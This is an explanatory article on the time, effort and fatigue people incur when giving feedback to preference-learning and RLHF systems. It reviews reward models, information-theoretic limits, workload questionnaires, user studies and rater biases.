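# Human effort in preference learning: what feedback costs people and how AI systems can ask for less

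## How systems learn preferences from people, and what an answer costs

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their judgments. It is hard to define exactly what counts as a well-cleaned table, and few people could steer a four-legged robot through a good walking gait by hand, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Preference learning turns these choices into a numerical score that a machine can then try to raise. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system is trained to raise a score fitted to human judgments. Developers have used it for simulated robots, video games and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

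For each choice, a person compares the options, decides and presses a key. They may have to do this several hundred times before the system behaves well. The burden of feedback is the time, mental effort, physical effort and frustration this involves. Burden matters because people's time is valuable and because tired or confused people answer less reliably, so a system that asks too much may learn less from each reply.

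### Once round the loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the loop the form that most later work follows. They wanted to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games without giving the learning program the task's own score. The program first acts more or less at random, and the system cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long. The system then shows a person two clips and asks which is better, a request called a query. The person can choose one, call them equally good, or say they can't be compared, in which case the system discards the answer. The system trains a neural network, called the reward model, to give scores that agree as closely as possible with the choices so far. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the program's behaviour to increase the predicted reward,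 and the new behaviour supplies clips for further queries.

When Christiano and colleagues gathered simulated answers only at the start of training, the system did badly. In the game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which produced very long rallies. Early clips show early behaviour, so a reward model fitted to them has little relevant data once the behaviour changes. At least in this setting, then, queries have to be spread over the whole of training, which is less convenient for the person than answering them all at the start.

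A reward model need not be a neural network. In much of robotics it is a weighted sum of a few quantities that the designer has picked, say the speed of an arm carrying a cup and its distance from the stove, and learning consists in finding the weights. Either way the system needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two options,

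P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Only the difference between the rewards matters. The formula predicts that a person will pick A about 88% of the time when A is better by 2, and about 52.5% of the time when A is better by 0.1. Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted reward over each clip, put the totals into this formula, and trained the network to give high probability to the choices people had made. The formula's error rate approaches zero as the difference grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so the assumed error rate never falls below 5%.

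With only a few weights to find, a system can do better than a single best guess: it can keep a probability for every candidate setting of the weights and revise all of them after each answer. Bayes' rule gives the revision. For weights w,

P(w | answer) = P(answer | w) × P(w) / P(answer)

where P(w) is the probability before the answer and the Bradley–Terry formula supplies P(answer | w). Suppose the robot's owner cares either about keeping the cup away from the stove or about speed, and the system gives each possibility 50%. It shows a slow path that stays clear of the stove and a fast one that passes close to it. If the owner cares about the stove, the slow path is better by 2; if about speed, it is worse by 2. The owner picks the slow path, and the probability that the stove matters rises from 50% to 88%. A second answer of the same kind takes it to 98%. Had the two paths differed by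 only 0.1 under either hypothesis, the first answer would have moved the probability to 52.5% and no further, at much the same cost to the owner.

Bıyık's doctoral thesis on robots that learn from comparisons, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), uses this Bayesian approach. Bıyık notes that reward functions with many parameters are hard to learn this way in practice, so most of the thesis uses simple ones. The networks used by Christiano and colleagues had far too many weights for this approach. They trained three networks on different samples of the answers and used disagreement among the three as a rough measure of the system's uncertainty.

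### One user or many annotators

Psychologists were asking people to choose between pairs of things long before anyone used such choices to train machines. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone proposed his law of comparative judgment, which treats each choice as a noisy measurement of an underlying quantity. Combining many choices yields a scale, even for things with no natural unit, such as attitudes. Ernst Zermelo described a similar model at about the same time for ranking chess players from incomplete tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model equivalent to Zermelo's in 1952.

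Complaints about the effort came with decision-support software, which advises a person on a choice and therefore has to know what that person values. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013), in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, pointed out that the probabilities in a medical model stay the same from one patient to the next while the preferences do not, so the software has to question every new patient afresh, which is "long and tedious". *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) has almost the same phrase, and adds that most systems demanded all the answers before they told the user anything about the solution. (Both papers date from the late 1990s; the years are those of the online copies.)

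Chajewska and colleagues studied the choice of prenatal tests for Down's syndrome, using a simplified model with 22 possible outcomes. The textbook method asks the patient, for each outcome, to name the probability at which she would be indifferent between that outcome and a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, which is her own death. They proposed instead to sort earlier people's full answers into a few groups and use a handful of yes-or-no questions to place each new patient in one. New patients answer fewer questions because earlier people have already answered the full set. They tested this only on a small database.

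Christiano and colleagues got most of their feedback on the standard tasks from contractors, who read a description of one or two sentences and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. These contractors were annotators, people paid to produce training data, whereas a user gives feedback to a system that adapts to that user. Developers of language models use annotators on a larger scale. The annotators compare or rank several written answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from the rankings, and the finished chatbot serves people who never took part in the ranking. AI models can now supply some of these labels.

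Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that further reductions in feedback were already bringing diminishing returns. This seems reasonable for a developer, at least for tasks that an untrained person can judge in a few seconds, but it does not apply to personalisation. The owner of a kitchen robot is not paid to answer questions and cannot pass the job to someone else, because the robot has to learn the owner's own taste. If the robot needed five hours of answers before it was usable, the owner would probably return it.

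Annotators disagree with one another, which makes their preferences harder to learn. Bıyık notes that a single reward function fails to represent people who have different objectives. Christiano and colleagues found in their Atari experiments that human answers often worked only as well as 40% fewer simulated, error-free answers. They named inconsistency between contractors as one possible cause, along with mistakes and the uneven pace of labelling. Learning from a single user avoids disagreement between annotators, though that user can still make mistakes or change their mind.

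### How much one answer can carry

Information theory sets an upper limit on how much a system can learn from an answer, whatever the learning method. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured information as the logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities. When the logarithm is base 2, the unit is the bit. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely alternatives, and ten bits are enough to identify one possibility among 1,024.

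Entropy extends the measure to alternatives that are not equally likely. For a yes-or-no matter in which one outcome has probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy H(p) is 1 bit when p is one half and falls to 0 as the outcome becomes certain. If a person prefers A or B, with nothing known beforehand about which, and reports the wrong one with probability e, their answer has one bit of entropy. H(e) of that is noise, because even someone who knew the person's true preference could not predict whether the answer would be wrong. The system can therefore learn at most 1 − H(e) bits about the preference from the answer.

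| Error rate | Most that one answer can carry | Answers needed for 10 bits, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 5% | 0.71 bits | about 14 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | about 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | about 36 |

The fall is steep. If a person is right four times in five, each answer carries little more than a quarter of the information in a perfect one. Actual answers usually carry less than the ceiling, which assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the system is already 90% sure that the person prefers A, and the person errs 10% of the time, the answer provides about 0.21 bits instead of 0.53.

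Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate depends on the difference in reward between the two options. When the difference is 2, people err 12% of the time, and an answer provides at most 0.47 bits about which option is better. At a difference of 0.1, the error rate rises to 47.5% and the information falls to about 0.002 bits. A close pair can still be useful if people may answer "equally good", because a tie indicates that the two rewards are close. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as there were not too many of them.

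They trained each simulated robot on 700 human comparisons. If the 5% error floor they assumed but did not measure is right, those answers carried at most about 500 bits in total, as much as 100 characters on the 32-symbol teletype that Shannon used as an example. Bıyık also criticises comparisons in general for carrying little information. A demonstration records what the person did at every step, while a comparison records only which of two whole stretches of behaviour the person preferred. He proposes choosing queries by how much information their answers are expected to provide.

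### Why a count of queries is not a measure of burden

Papers on preference learning commonly report how many queries a method needed. This number is easy to record, and it may be an adequate measure of human effort within one experiment, where every query looks alike, but it is misleading across experiments. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work by Akrour and colleagues but used less than ten times as much human time, because they showed people clips of a second or two, while the earlier studies had people compare whole runs. The query count therefore overstates the increase in human time by a factor of at least ten.

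In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. At that pace, 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes, and the 5,500 collected for each Atari game take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. The paper reports 30 minutes to five hours for the experiments with human answers, which fits the faster end of these estimates, though its introduction gives a minimum of fifteen minutes. The researchers themselves taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 queries in under an hour.

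Even for the same task, the number of queries depends on how long the designer makes the clips. When clips were very short, people needed a while to understand what they were seeing. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The reward model learned more from each clip when clips were longer, but less per frame. A designer could therefore reduce the number of queries by lengthening the clips, yet save the person little or no time.

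Questions also differ in how hard they are to answer. *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (Hui and Boutilier, 2012) describes the gamble question, in which the person must name an exact probability, as extremely informative but practically impossible to answer with confidence. The yes-or-no version, which fixes the probability and asks only whether the person would take the gamble, is easier but provides less information. It also becomes harder as the system gets closer to the answer and the alternatives become nearly equal in appeal. A method that asks for exact probabilities would need fewer questions but could well be more tiring.

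Hui and Boutilier also asked people the same yes-or-no question in two ways, about a PowerPoint toolbar that suggests text styles. Thirteen people saw descriptions and screenshots and imagined using each alternative. Another eight did ten highlighting tasks with each alternative before answering. Each task took four separate formatting changes when the toolbar didn't help, so a single answer could require as many as 80 changes. Hui and Boutilier concluded that hands-on trial helped people understand options that involve chance and gave a more accurate picture of their preferences, though with groups this small the comparison is only suggestive.

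Some queries are also physically demanding. In an experiment in Bıyık's thesis, three people judged the gaits of a lower-body exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the wearer's legs. The wearer can hardly judge a gait without walking in it. The query method learned to avoid gaits that the wearer would probably dislike, and the experimenters left such gaits out of the final validation trials to spare the wearers discomfort. The length of a trial doesn't measure how unpleasant it was, which is one reason researchers also give people workload questionnaires.

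## Measuring the effort of giving feedback

The best known of these questionnaires is NASA-TLX, the NASA Task Load Index. Hart and Staveland published it in 1988 after three years of development at NASA's Ames Research Center. Once a person has finished a task, they rate six aspects of it, the subscales, from 0 to 100 in steps of five:

- mental demand: how much thinking and perceiving the task took
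- physical demand: how much bodily work it took
- temporal demand: how rushed the person felt
- performance: how well they think they did, with a poor result scoring high
- effort: how hard they had to work to do that well
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt

The other half of the questionnaire is a small exercise in preference learning. The person goes through all 15 pairs of subscales and picks, in each pair, the one that mattered more to their workload. The number of times they pick a subscale is its weight w, and with ratings r the overall score is

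workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Suppose someone has just judged a hundred pairs of video clips. They rate mental demand 70, physical demand 10, temporal demand 30, performance 20, effort 60 and frustration 50. They pick mental demand five times, effort four, frustration three, temporal demand two, performance once and physical demand never. Their weighted score is about 55. The plain average of the six ratings is 40, because it counts physical demand as much as mental demand.

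Many researchers skip the 15 pairwise comparisons and report the plain average, called Raw TLX. Some evidence favours this shorter form, but *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025), which used NASA-TLX to measure the workload of filling in NASA-TLX, warns that the weighted and plain averages can differ greatly in particular cases. Other researchers change the items. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which compares three ways of demonstrating a task to a robot, participants rated mental demand, physical demand, effort, frustration and satisfaction with their teaching from 1 to 7, but not time pressure. This is fine within one study, but sharing the name NASA-TLX doesn't make its composite score comparable with one from another paper.

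An overall score can also hide the exchange of one kind of work for another. *DexDirect* (2026) compares ways of collecting demonstrations for a robot arm. Pushing the arm by hand had an overall raw score of 2.01, against 3.08 for TeleDex, a remote-control system. Mental demand fell from 3.19 to 1.77 and frustration from 2.79 to 1.47, but the operators had to move the arm themselves. Most people would accept that exchange, though someone with a bad shoulder might not.

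### One question, or none

The Paas scale is much shorter, with a single question about how much mental effort a task took. Its nine possible answers run from "very, very low mental effort" to "very, very high mental effort", according to 1Cademy's *Effort Rating*. Fred Paas introduced it in 1992 in research on how students learn statistics. It takes a few seconds, so researchers can repeat it during a session, but it leaves out physical effort, time pressure and annoyance. Such a rating is useful even when researchers can score people's answers, because people can perform just as well under a heavier load by trying harder.

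Both instruments depend on memory, and when people are asked affects their ratings. In experiments where student teachers solved six problems in a row, a single rating at the end was higher than the average of their ratings after each problem, and the harder problems seemed to predict it best. *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* reports a similar discrepancy for a series of complex tasks, though not for simple ones, and favours a rating after every task. A single rating after fifty comparisons may therefore mostly reflect the few hardest ones.

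Usability questions are more about the tool than the work of giving feedback. In the System Usability Scale, which Brooke published in 1996, people rate their agreement with statements about whether a system was easy to use or needlessly complex. Such ratings can help detect problems like an awkward slider that makes an easy judgment tiresome, but they are less useful for predicting how a person will feel at the two-hundredth query.

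Researchers can also infer effort from behaviour. In the secondary-task method, the person does a simple extra task alongside the main one, such as pressing a key whenever a circle changes colour. The more attention the main task takes, the longer they should take to notice the change. This measures load as it happens and doesn't rely on memory or on each person's idea of what counts as high effort. But the extra task adds some load of its own, and a slow reaction may only mean that the person's hands were busy.

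Response time, measured from when a query appears to when the person answers, takes no extra effort to record and is itself part of the burden. It is an ambiguous sign of mental effort, because a slow answer may come from a hard choice, a long clip or an interruption, and a quick one from an easy choice or carelessness. Researchers often pair it with a questionnaire, as in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study with paralysed users.

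We have little reason to expect all these measures to agree. DeLeeuw and Mayer (2008) gave 155 college students a multimedia lesson on electric motors. They collected the students' mental-effort ratings and their reaction times on a secondary task at eight points in the lesson, and asked at the end how difficult the lesson had been. The correlations among the three measures were generally low.

### Four kinds of feedback

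Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, applied most of these instruments to giving feedback. They recruited 150 workers online and analysed the 144 who completed the study properly, 72 in each of two domains. One domain was a game in which the player lands a spacecraft upright between two flags. The other was captioning photographs with single words. Each participant answered five queries for each of four kinds of feedback, and the researchers balanced the order across participants.

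- Demonstrating: flying the lander with four keys, or typing a caption.
- Thumbs up or down: judging a video of one landing, or one caption.
- Choosing between two: picking the better of two landing videos, or of two captions.
- Marking the good part: setting the ends of a slider around the best stretch of a landing, or selecting the squares of a grid that best justified a caption.

Participants pressed a key whenever a circle turned pink throughout the study, and they rated their confidence after each answer. After each set of five, they answered the Paas question, the frustration item from NASA-TLX and three usability items. At the end, they ranked the four kinds of feedback. Koppol and colleagues left out the rest of both questionnaires to avoid tiring people. Apart from the final ranking, the table gives only statistically significant differences.

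| Measure | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated mental effort | Marking hardest; choosing harder than thumbs | Marking hardest |
| Response time | Marking longest; choosing longer than thumbs or demonstrating | Marking longest |
| Reaction to the circle | Slower when demonstrating than when giving thumbs | Fastest when marking |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for demonstrating and thumbs than for choosing and marking | Highest for demonstrating, then thumbs |
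| Frustration and usability | Marking worst on every item | Marking worst on every item; choosing more needlessly complex than thumbs |
| Order of preference | Demonstrating, choosing, thumbs, marking | Thumbs, choosing, demonstrating, marking |

Koppol and colleagues found that people rated demonstrating much easier than marking good steps, and in the lander task they liked it best. The researchers had expected the burden to grow with the number of possible responses, which would have made demonstrating by far the hardest. If a landing lasts T steps and the pilot has four actions at each, there are 4^T possible demonstrations, or over a million when T is 10. Marking any subset of those 10 steps as good allows 2^T responses, or 1,024, while a thumbs-up and a choice between two clips allow two each. The researchers suggest that people take mental shortcuts instead of considering every possible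 flight before pressing a key, or every word they know before typing a caption.

The number of possible answers also doesn't explain why people in the lander task found choosing between two videos harder than giving a thumbs up or down, since both offer two answers. Choosing meant watching two videos instead of one, which probably accounts for much of the extra time and perhaps for the extra effort. In the captions task, choosing meant reading only one more word, and the difference in rated effort was not significant. How much a person has to watch or read before answering seems to matter at least as much as the number of possible answers.

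Demonstrating is easy on a keyboard but may not be on a physical robot. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares NASA-TLX ratings from 12 people who answered preference queries with ratings from 12 other people in an earlier study who corrected a robot by guiding its arm. Mean physical demand was 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the guiding. The researchers found no evidence that the queries were mentally harder, though a comparison of two groups of 12 from separate studies could easily miss a moderate difference.

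People do not always prefer the method that takes the least effort. Participants in the lander task ranked choosing between two landings above giving a thumbs up or down, even though they rated choosing as harder and spent longer on it. Perhaps people find it unsatisfying to judge a mediocre landing with nothing to compare it to, but Koppol and colleagues did not test this. A designer who considered only rated effort would have picked the method that participants liked less.

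### Why the measures conflicted

In the captions task, the two measures of mental load gave opposite results. People rated marking the good part as the hardest kind of feedback, but they reacted to the pink circle faster while marking than at any other time, which would make marking the least demanding kind of feedback in the study if slow reactions indicate a heavy load.

Koppol and colleagues point out that people also spent longest on the feedback they found hard. They suggest that the extra time gave people more chances to respond to the circle, which may have affected their reaction times. They also acknowledge that unknown factors may influence how hard a task feels, and cite DeLeeuw and Mayer for a similar disagreement.

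The explanation about time is plausible. Someone selecting squares on a still photograph can safely glance at the circle between clicks, but someone halfway through a landing cannot. Participants in the lander task did react more slowly when demonstrating than when giving a thumbs-up. If this explanation is right, reaction time reflects how intense the work is at a given moment, while the rating also reflects how long the work lasted and how annoying it was. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the researchers did not vary duration and difficulty separately. If so, the rating is the better guide to burden, because burden depends on all the work of answering the queries and not just the most intense moment.

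### Time and quality together

Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) timed people's answers and also scored their quality, which Koppol and colleagues did not report, in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*. Participants watched short videos and checked a sentence meant to describe each one. For example, the sentence might describe a person carrying bags of books upstairs when the person was actually carrying paper towels. The researchers divided the participants among four input methods: answering yes or no to whether the sentence was accurate, selecting the wrong words, selecting the wrong words and typing replacements, or rewriting the sentence freely. Each participant used a single method to check up to 100 descriptions within 30 minutes.

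Half the descriptions were right, a quarter had one error, 15% had two, and 10% were wrong throughout. Participants received extra credit, and their median age was 20. The researchers excluded 13 of the 149 participants because their average quality score was below 60%, which left 31 to 35 people for each method.

To score quality, Shahriari and colleagues split each sentence into components. "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor" has four: the subject, the action, the object and the place. The score is

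quality = correct decisions / number of components

A participant who corrects a wrong object and leaves the other three components alone scores 4/4, and one who overlooks the error scores 3/4. A yes-or-no answer scores 1 or 0. Free text and typed corrections can score above 1 if the person adds accurate details, so the scale favors methods that involve typing.

The main analysis also leaves out descriptions with no errors, because they contain nothing to correct. The right yes-or-no answer was therefore always no, and a participant who rejected every description would have had a perfect score. Shahriari and colleagues repeated the analysis with the error-free descriptions included and found the same overall trends, which is somewhat reassuring. They advise readers to rely more on relative trends and changes over time than on the absolute scores.

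The study measured effort by response time, adjusted for clip length and number of components. Yes-or-no answers were fastest, followed by selecting words. The two typing methods, free text and typed corrections, took longest, with no significant difference between them overall. Free text had the highest quality, and the other three methods did not differ significantly from one another. People who typed corrections spent far longer than people who answered yes or no, with no detectable gain in quality.

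All four groups sped up, mostly between the first 25 descriptions and the next 25. Quality held until the last quarter of the session and then fell, most of all for free text, which went from the best scores to below those for selecting and correcting words. In the same quarter, free text became faster than typed correction. Since its scores fell at the same time, people seem to have begun writing less carefully, though anyone who saw only the response times would probably have attributed the change to practice.

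Shahriari and colleagues then used the feedback to train two models that take in video and text and tested how often each correctly judged whether a description matched its video.

| Feedback used in training | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Selected words | 80% | 57% |
| Typed corrections | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Selecting words took people longer than answering yes or no, yet it made LLaVA-NeXT-Video only marginally more accurate and Video-LLaVA less accurate. The gain for LLaVA-NeXT-Video was smaller than the rounded figures show. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that selecting words adds noise because people disagree about which words are wrong, whereas a yes-or-no answer is clear. Free-text feedback produced the best models but took several times as long.

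The researchers also tried to get the benefit of free text with less human effort by having a language model turn the simpler feedback into full sentences. This worked well with typed corrections, raising Video-LLaVA from 68% to 82%, above its result with free text written by people. The same model fell from 65% to 26% with yes-or-no answers, because those answers indicated only that something was wrong and the language model made up the rest.

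These accuracy figures may be unreliable because the test set came from only ten clips. The prompt format also put the person's feedback next to the description, so a model could have gotten part of its score by reading the feedback instead of watching the video.

### Effort by assumption

A simulated user cannot fill in a questionnaire, so researchers who compare methods in simulation have to decide how much effort each kind of answer takes. Researchers at Stanford University did this for Active-MoSH, a method they introduced in 2025, and later timed real people as well. Active-MoSH helps someone choose among options that trade one goal against another. In internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer, for example, a plan that covers more of the tumour may also expose the bladder to more radiation. For each goal, the user sets a hard bound, the worst result they would accept, and a soft bound,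 the result they would like. They then look at a few plans, move one bound and look again.

To compare this with other feedback, the researchers gave each simulated user ten "interaction units". Choosing between two options uses 1 unit because it takes a single judgment. Moving a bound uses 2 because the user must decide which bound to move and how far. Ranking k items uses k. The researchers considered k log k, since the work of sorting a list grows at about that rate, but chose k for simplicity. They acknowledge that these values are subjective, and they also ran a version in which every answer uses 1 unit.

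In the user study, online workers chose a magazine cover from AI-generated pictures of Albert Einstein or Barack Obama. More realistic pictures tended to have duller colours, and the right balance between realism and colour differed by magazine. Participants used all four kinds of feedback, and the researchers timed each answer. The ratios below are the mean time for each kind of feedback divided by the mean time for choosing between two options.

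| Feedback | Units assumed | Mean time (standard deviation) | Ratio to a choice between two | Revised units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two | 1 | 2.8 s (1.4) | 1 | 1 |
| Moving a bound | 2 | 9.7 s (4.7) | 3.5 | 3 |
| Ranking everything shown | k | 11.5 s (12.3) | 4.1 | 4 |
| Ranking the top three | k | 16.7 s (14.0) | 6.0 | 5 |

The original units favored the researchers' own method. Ten units allowed either ten choices between two items, which took about 28 seconds, or five bound changes, which took about 49 seconds. The revised units remove most of this advantage, although 6 units would be closer than 5 for ranking the top three. Ranking the top three took longer than ranking everything, which is odd because a person who ranks everything also has to find the top three. The researchers suggest that deciding which items to rank adds a step, but the standard deviations are about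 as large as the means, so the difference may be noise.

The researchers reran two of the simulations with the revised units, which compare the methods more fairly. In the radiotherapy problem, Active-MoSH, which has users set bounds, reached 97% of the best attainable score, against 77% for choosing between two options and about 80% for either kind of ranking. In a structural engineering problem, choosing between two options reached 97%, and a version of Active-MoSH that shows users what they might gain by relaxing a bound reached 99%. That lead is smaller than the standard error of the result for choosing between two options, so the advantage of setting bounds more or less disappears in this problem.

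The researchers also had participants rate whether each kind of feedback took "a lot of mental effort to use". They link the slowness of setting bounds to the mental effort of choosing exact values on a slider and, citing the user study, list the difficulty of expressing preferences at several levels as one of the method's limitations. Participants nevertheless trusted the results, giving the version that shows the gains from relaxing a bound an average of 4.50 for trust on a five-point scale, compared with 3.83 for choosing between two options. Some people may well think an answer that takes three times as long is worth giving if they trust the outcome more.

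The revised units also would not hold for every task. The 2.8 seconds is how long people took to choose between two still pictures with their realism and colour scores printed underneath. If the options were two ten-second videos of a robot, watching them one after the other would take 20 seconds before the person could choose, while moving a slider would take no longer than before.

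## How tiredness and hard questions change the answers

Late in a long session, a person comparing two robot videos may press the wrong key even though they know which video is better. They may have stopped watching closely and started picking whichever video is on the left. Or they may have no preference and make one up because they have to answer. Rested people can do all of these things too, and the remedy depends on which problem it is.

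Random error favours neither option, so asking more people helps. If five people judge the same pair and each independently errs 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time.

Shortcuts push the answers in one direction. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, describe several, such as favouring the first option on a list or giving the same response to every question. Another is anchoring, in which an earlier item sets the standard for later ones. If all annotators lean the same way, adding annotators doesn't remove the lean. Suppose each person's rating of a web page is its true quality, plus a bias b that everyone shares, plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. For the average of n ratings,

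expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

With a shared bias of 2 points and individual errors of 15, this comes to 229 for one annotator, 13 for 25 annotators and about 6 for 100. Adding annotators shrinks the part due to individual errors towards zero, but the 4 from the shared bias remains.

Preferences made up on the spot, which psychologists call constructed preferences, are harder to classify. The person has no settled view and forms one from whatever seems relevant at the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite two classic examples. People may choose A over B and then give B the higher score on a numerical scale, and they respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". Averaging across people smooths out some of the variation if they happen to notice different things, but the average still reflects any wording that draws everyone's attention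 to the same thing.

### Fatigue as falling sensitivity

One extra number lets the Bradley–Terry formula represent fatigue. Call it the sensitivity, β:

P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

When β is 1, this is the original formula. As β falls, the same advantage in reward influences the choice less, and at 0 the person picks at random.

Suppose a rested person errs 10% of the time on a certain kind of pair, so the better option is ahead by about 2.2. By the end of the session they err 20% of the time on pairs of the same kind, which means β has fallen from 1 to 0.63. The most information each answer can provide, 1 − H(e), has dropped from 0.53 bits to 0.28, so the same number of comparisons now yields about half as much information.

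The same fall in sensitivity affects easy and hard pairs differently:

| Lead of the better option | Errors, rested | Errors, tired | Bits per answer, rested | Bits per answer, tired | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 42% | 0.044 | 0.018 | 41% |
| 2.2 | 10% | 20% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 52% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 0.87 | 0.62 | 71% |

Pairs of options that are close in value carry little information, and they lose the largest share of it as people tire. A system that assumes a constant β will give the last answers as much weight as the first and become overconfident in what it has learned.

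Fatigue is hard to detect this way because β always multiplies the difference in reward between the two clips. If errors increase during training, the person may be tiring, or the robot may have improved so much that both clips now look good. A researcher can separate these explanations by showing pairs in random order, or by using equally difficult pairs early and late in the session.

### What happened to Bing's judges

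The largest measurements come from web search. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, analysed labels that Microsoft routinely collects to evaluate its search engine, Bing. In the main task, judges rate on a five-point scale how good a web page is for a given search. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Microsoft trained and audited the judges and paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

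| Effect on ratings | Size | Does it concern fatigue? |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the session | +1.09 points per hour | Yes |
| Labels already given in the session | +0.013 points per label | Yes |
| Local time of day | From 3.79 points below average to 2.71 above | Perhaps, mixed with mood and sleep |
| Day of the week | From 1.02 points below average to 1.22 above | Unclear |
| Each earlier page from the same website | +0.5 points | No, this is familiarity |

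As a session went on, judges gave higher scores, their consecutive scores became more alike, and they spent less time on each label. Thomas and colleagues think the judges were thinking less about each label, because a tired judge may find it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check it. This explanation is reasonable, but the analysis doesn't compare the late labels with known correct answers. It also fits poorly with some of the timing, since the rise was much steeper around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. than at other hours, and late at night scores fell as people kept working. Few people are worn out at 8 a.m., so something other than tiredness probably contributes.

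One point per hour is tiny compared with the differences between judges, whose typical scores ranged from 7 to 79. Using many judges partly cancels out those differences, but not a shift that affects everyone. Two versions of Bing usually differ by a few points at most, and the gap between the best and worst hours of the day is 6.5 points. If judges rated one version's results before dawn and the other's after lunch, the time of day could determine which version scored higher. Thomas and colleagues recommend releasing both sets of results to judges at the same time.

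The anchoring analysis used more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges. When the first label in a session was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". When it was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely to be "bad". Microsoft shuffles the pages, so the first page's quality should not predict the quality of the rest. Some of this effect may be leniency, since a generous judge is more likely to start with "perfect" and to use it again. But the match with the first label faded to chance after about ten labels, which is better evidence of anchoring because a judge's general leniency would not fade that quickly.

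For left-side bias, the researchers showed 1,000 untrained people two pages of search results that differed only in background colour. One was white and the other a glaring green that made the text hard to read. The green page won 32% of the votes when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. The choice formula can include this with a constant c that favours the left:

P(person chooses left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β(R(left) − R(right)) + c)))

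If everyone else preferred the white page, the two percentages imply that c is about 0.29. Given two equally good pages, these people would pick the left one 57% of the time. Under the same formula, fatigue could make a shortcut matter more, because position decides more of the choices if β falls and c stays the same. Thomas and colleagues suggest that tired judges might show stronger order effects, but they did not test this.

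Experienced judges were much less affected. Across about 5,000 pairs of result pages, being on the left raised a page's share of preferences by about 2%. Showing each page on the left half the time fixes this, because the bias then helps both pages equally.

### A shared state of mind

All the annotators on a project may work under the same strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful or distressing conditions could change what annotators reward. In their model, the reward itself depends on the annotator's state s:

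P(A over B, in state s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A | s) − R(B | s))))

Falling sensitivity pulls choices towards 50%, but a change in the annotator's state can reverse them. Suppose calm annotators value an accurate answer 1 unit more than a soothing one, and strained annotators value it 1 unit less. The calm group picks the accurate answer 73% of the time and the strained group 27%. If a third of the labels come from strained annotators, the accurate answer wins 58% of comparisons. If two thirds do, it wins only 42%, and the reward model learns to score the soothing answer higher.

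Changes in annotators' states act like ordinary noise if they are independent and cancel on average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that averaging does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, even when the annotators are independent, and that it reduces noise less when their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two annotators' errors, averaging a hundred annotators reduces noise only about as much as averaging nine independent ones.

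All of this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five testable predictions and a plan for an audit, but no data showing that the effect exists. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and that there is much less about people who rank chatbot answers.

The Bing results make shared shifts more plausible. In April 2021, one of Bing's scores fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight, though it normally moved by about 0.1 from day to day. The drop came mainly from judges in a few countries. In most of those countries, many people were observing a religious festival that had just begun. The drop disappeared when judges labelled the results again. Thomas and colleagues consider tired or hungry judges a plausible explanation but could not confirm it. However, these judges were rating single pages, not comparing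 pairs. If a judge's mood adds two points to everything, both options in a pairwise comparison gain equally and the choice doesn't change. A shift affects comparisons only if it helps one kind of answer more than another, and nobody has yet demonstrated such a shift.

### Do repeated choices wear people out?

Researchers who study travel and shopping often ask one person to make a series of hypothetical choices, such as between a cheap slow train and an expensive fast one. They analyse the answers with close relatives of the Bradley–Terry model. They call β the scale, and can use these models to test directly whether it falls.

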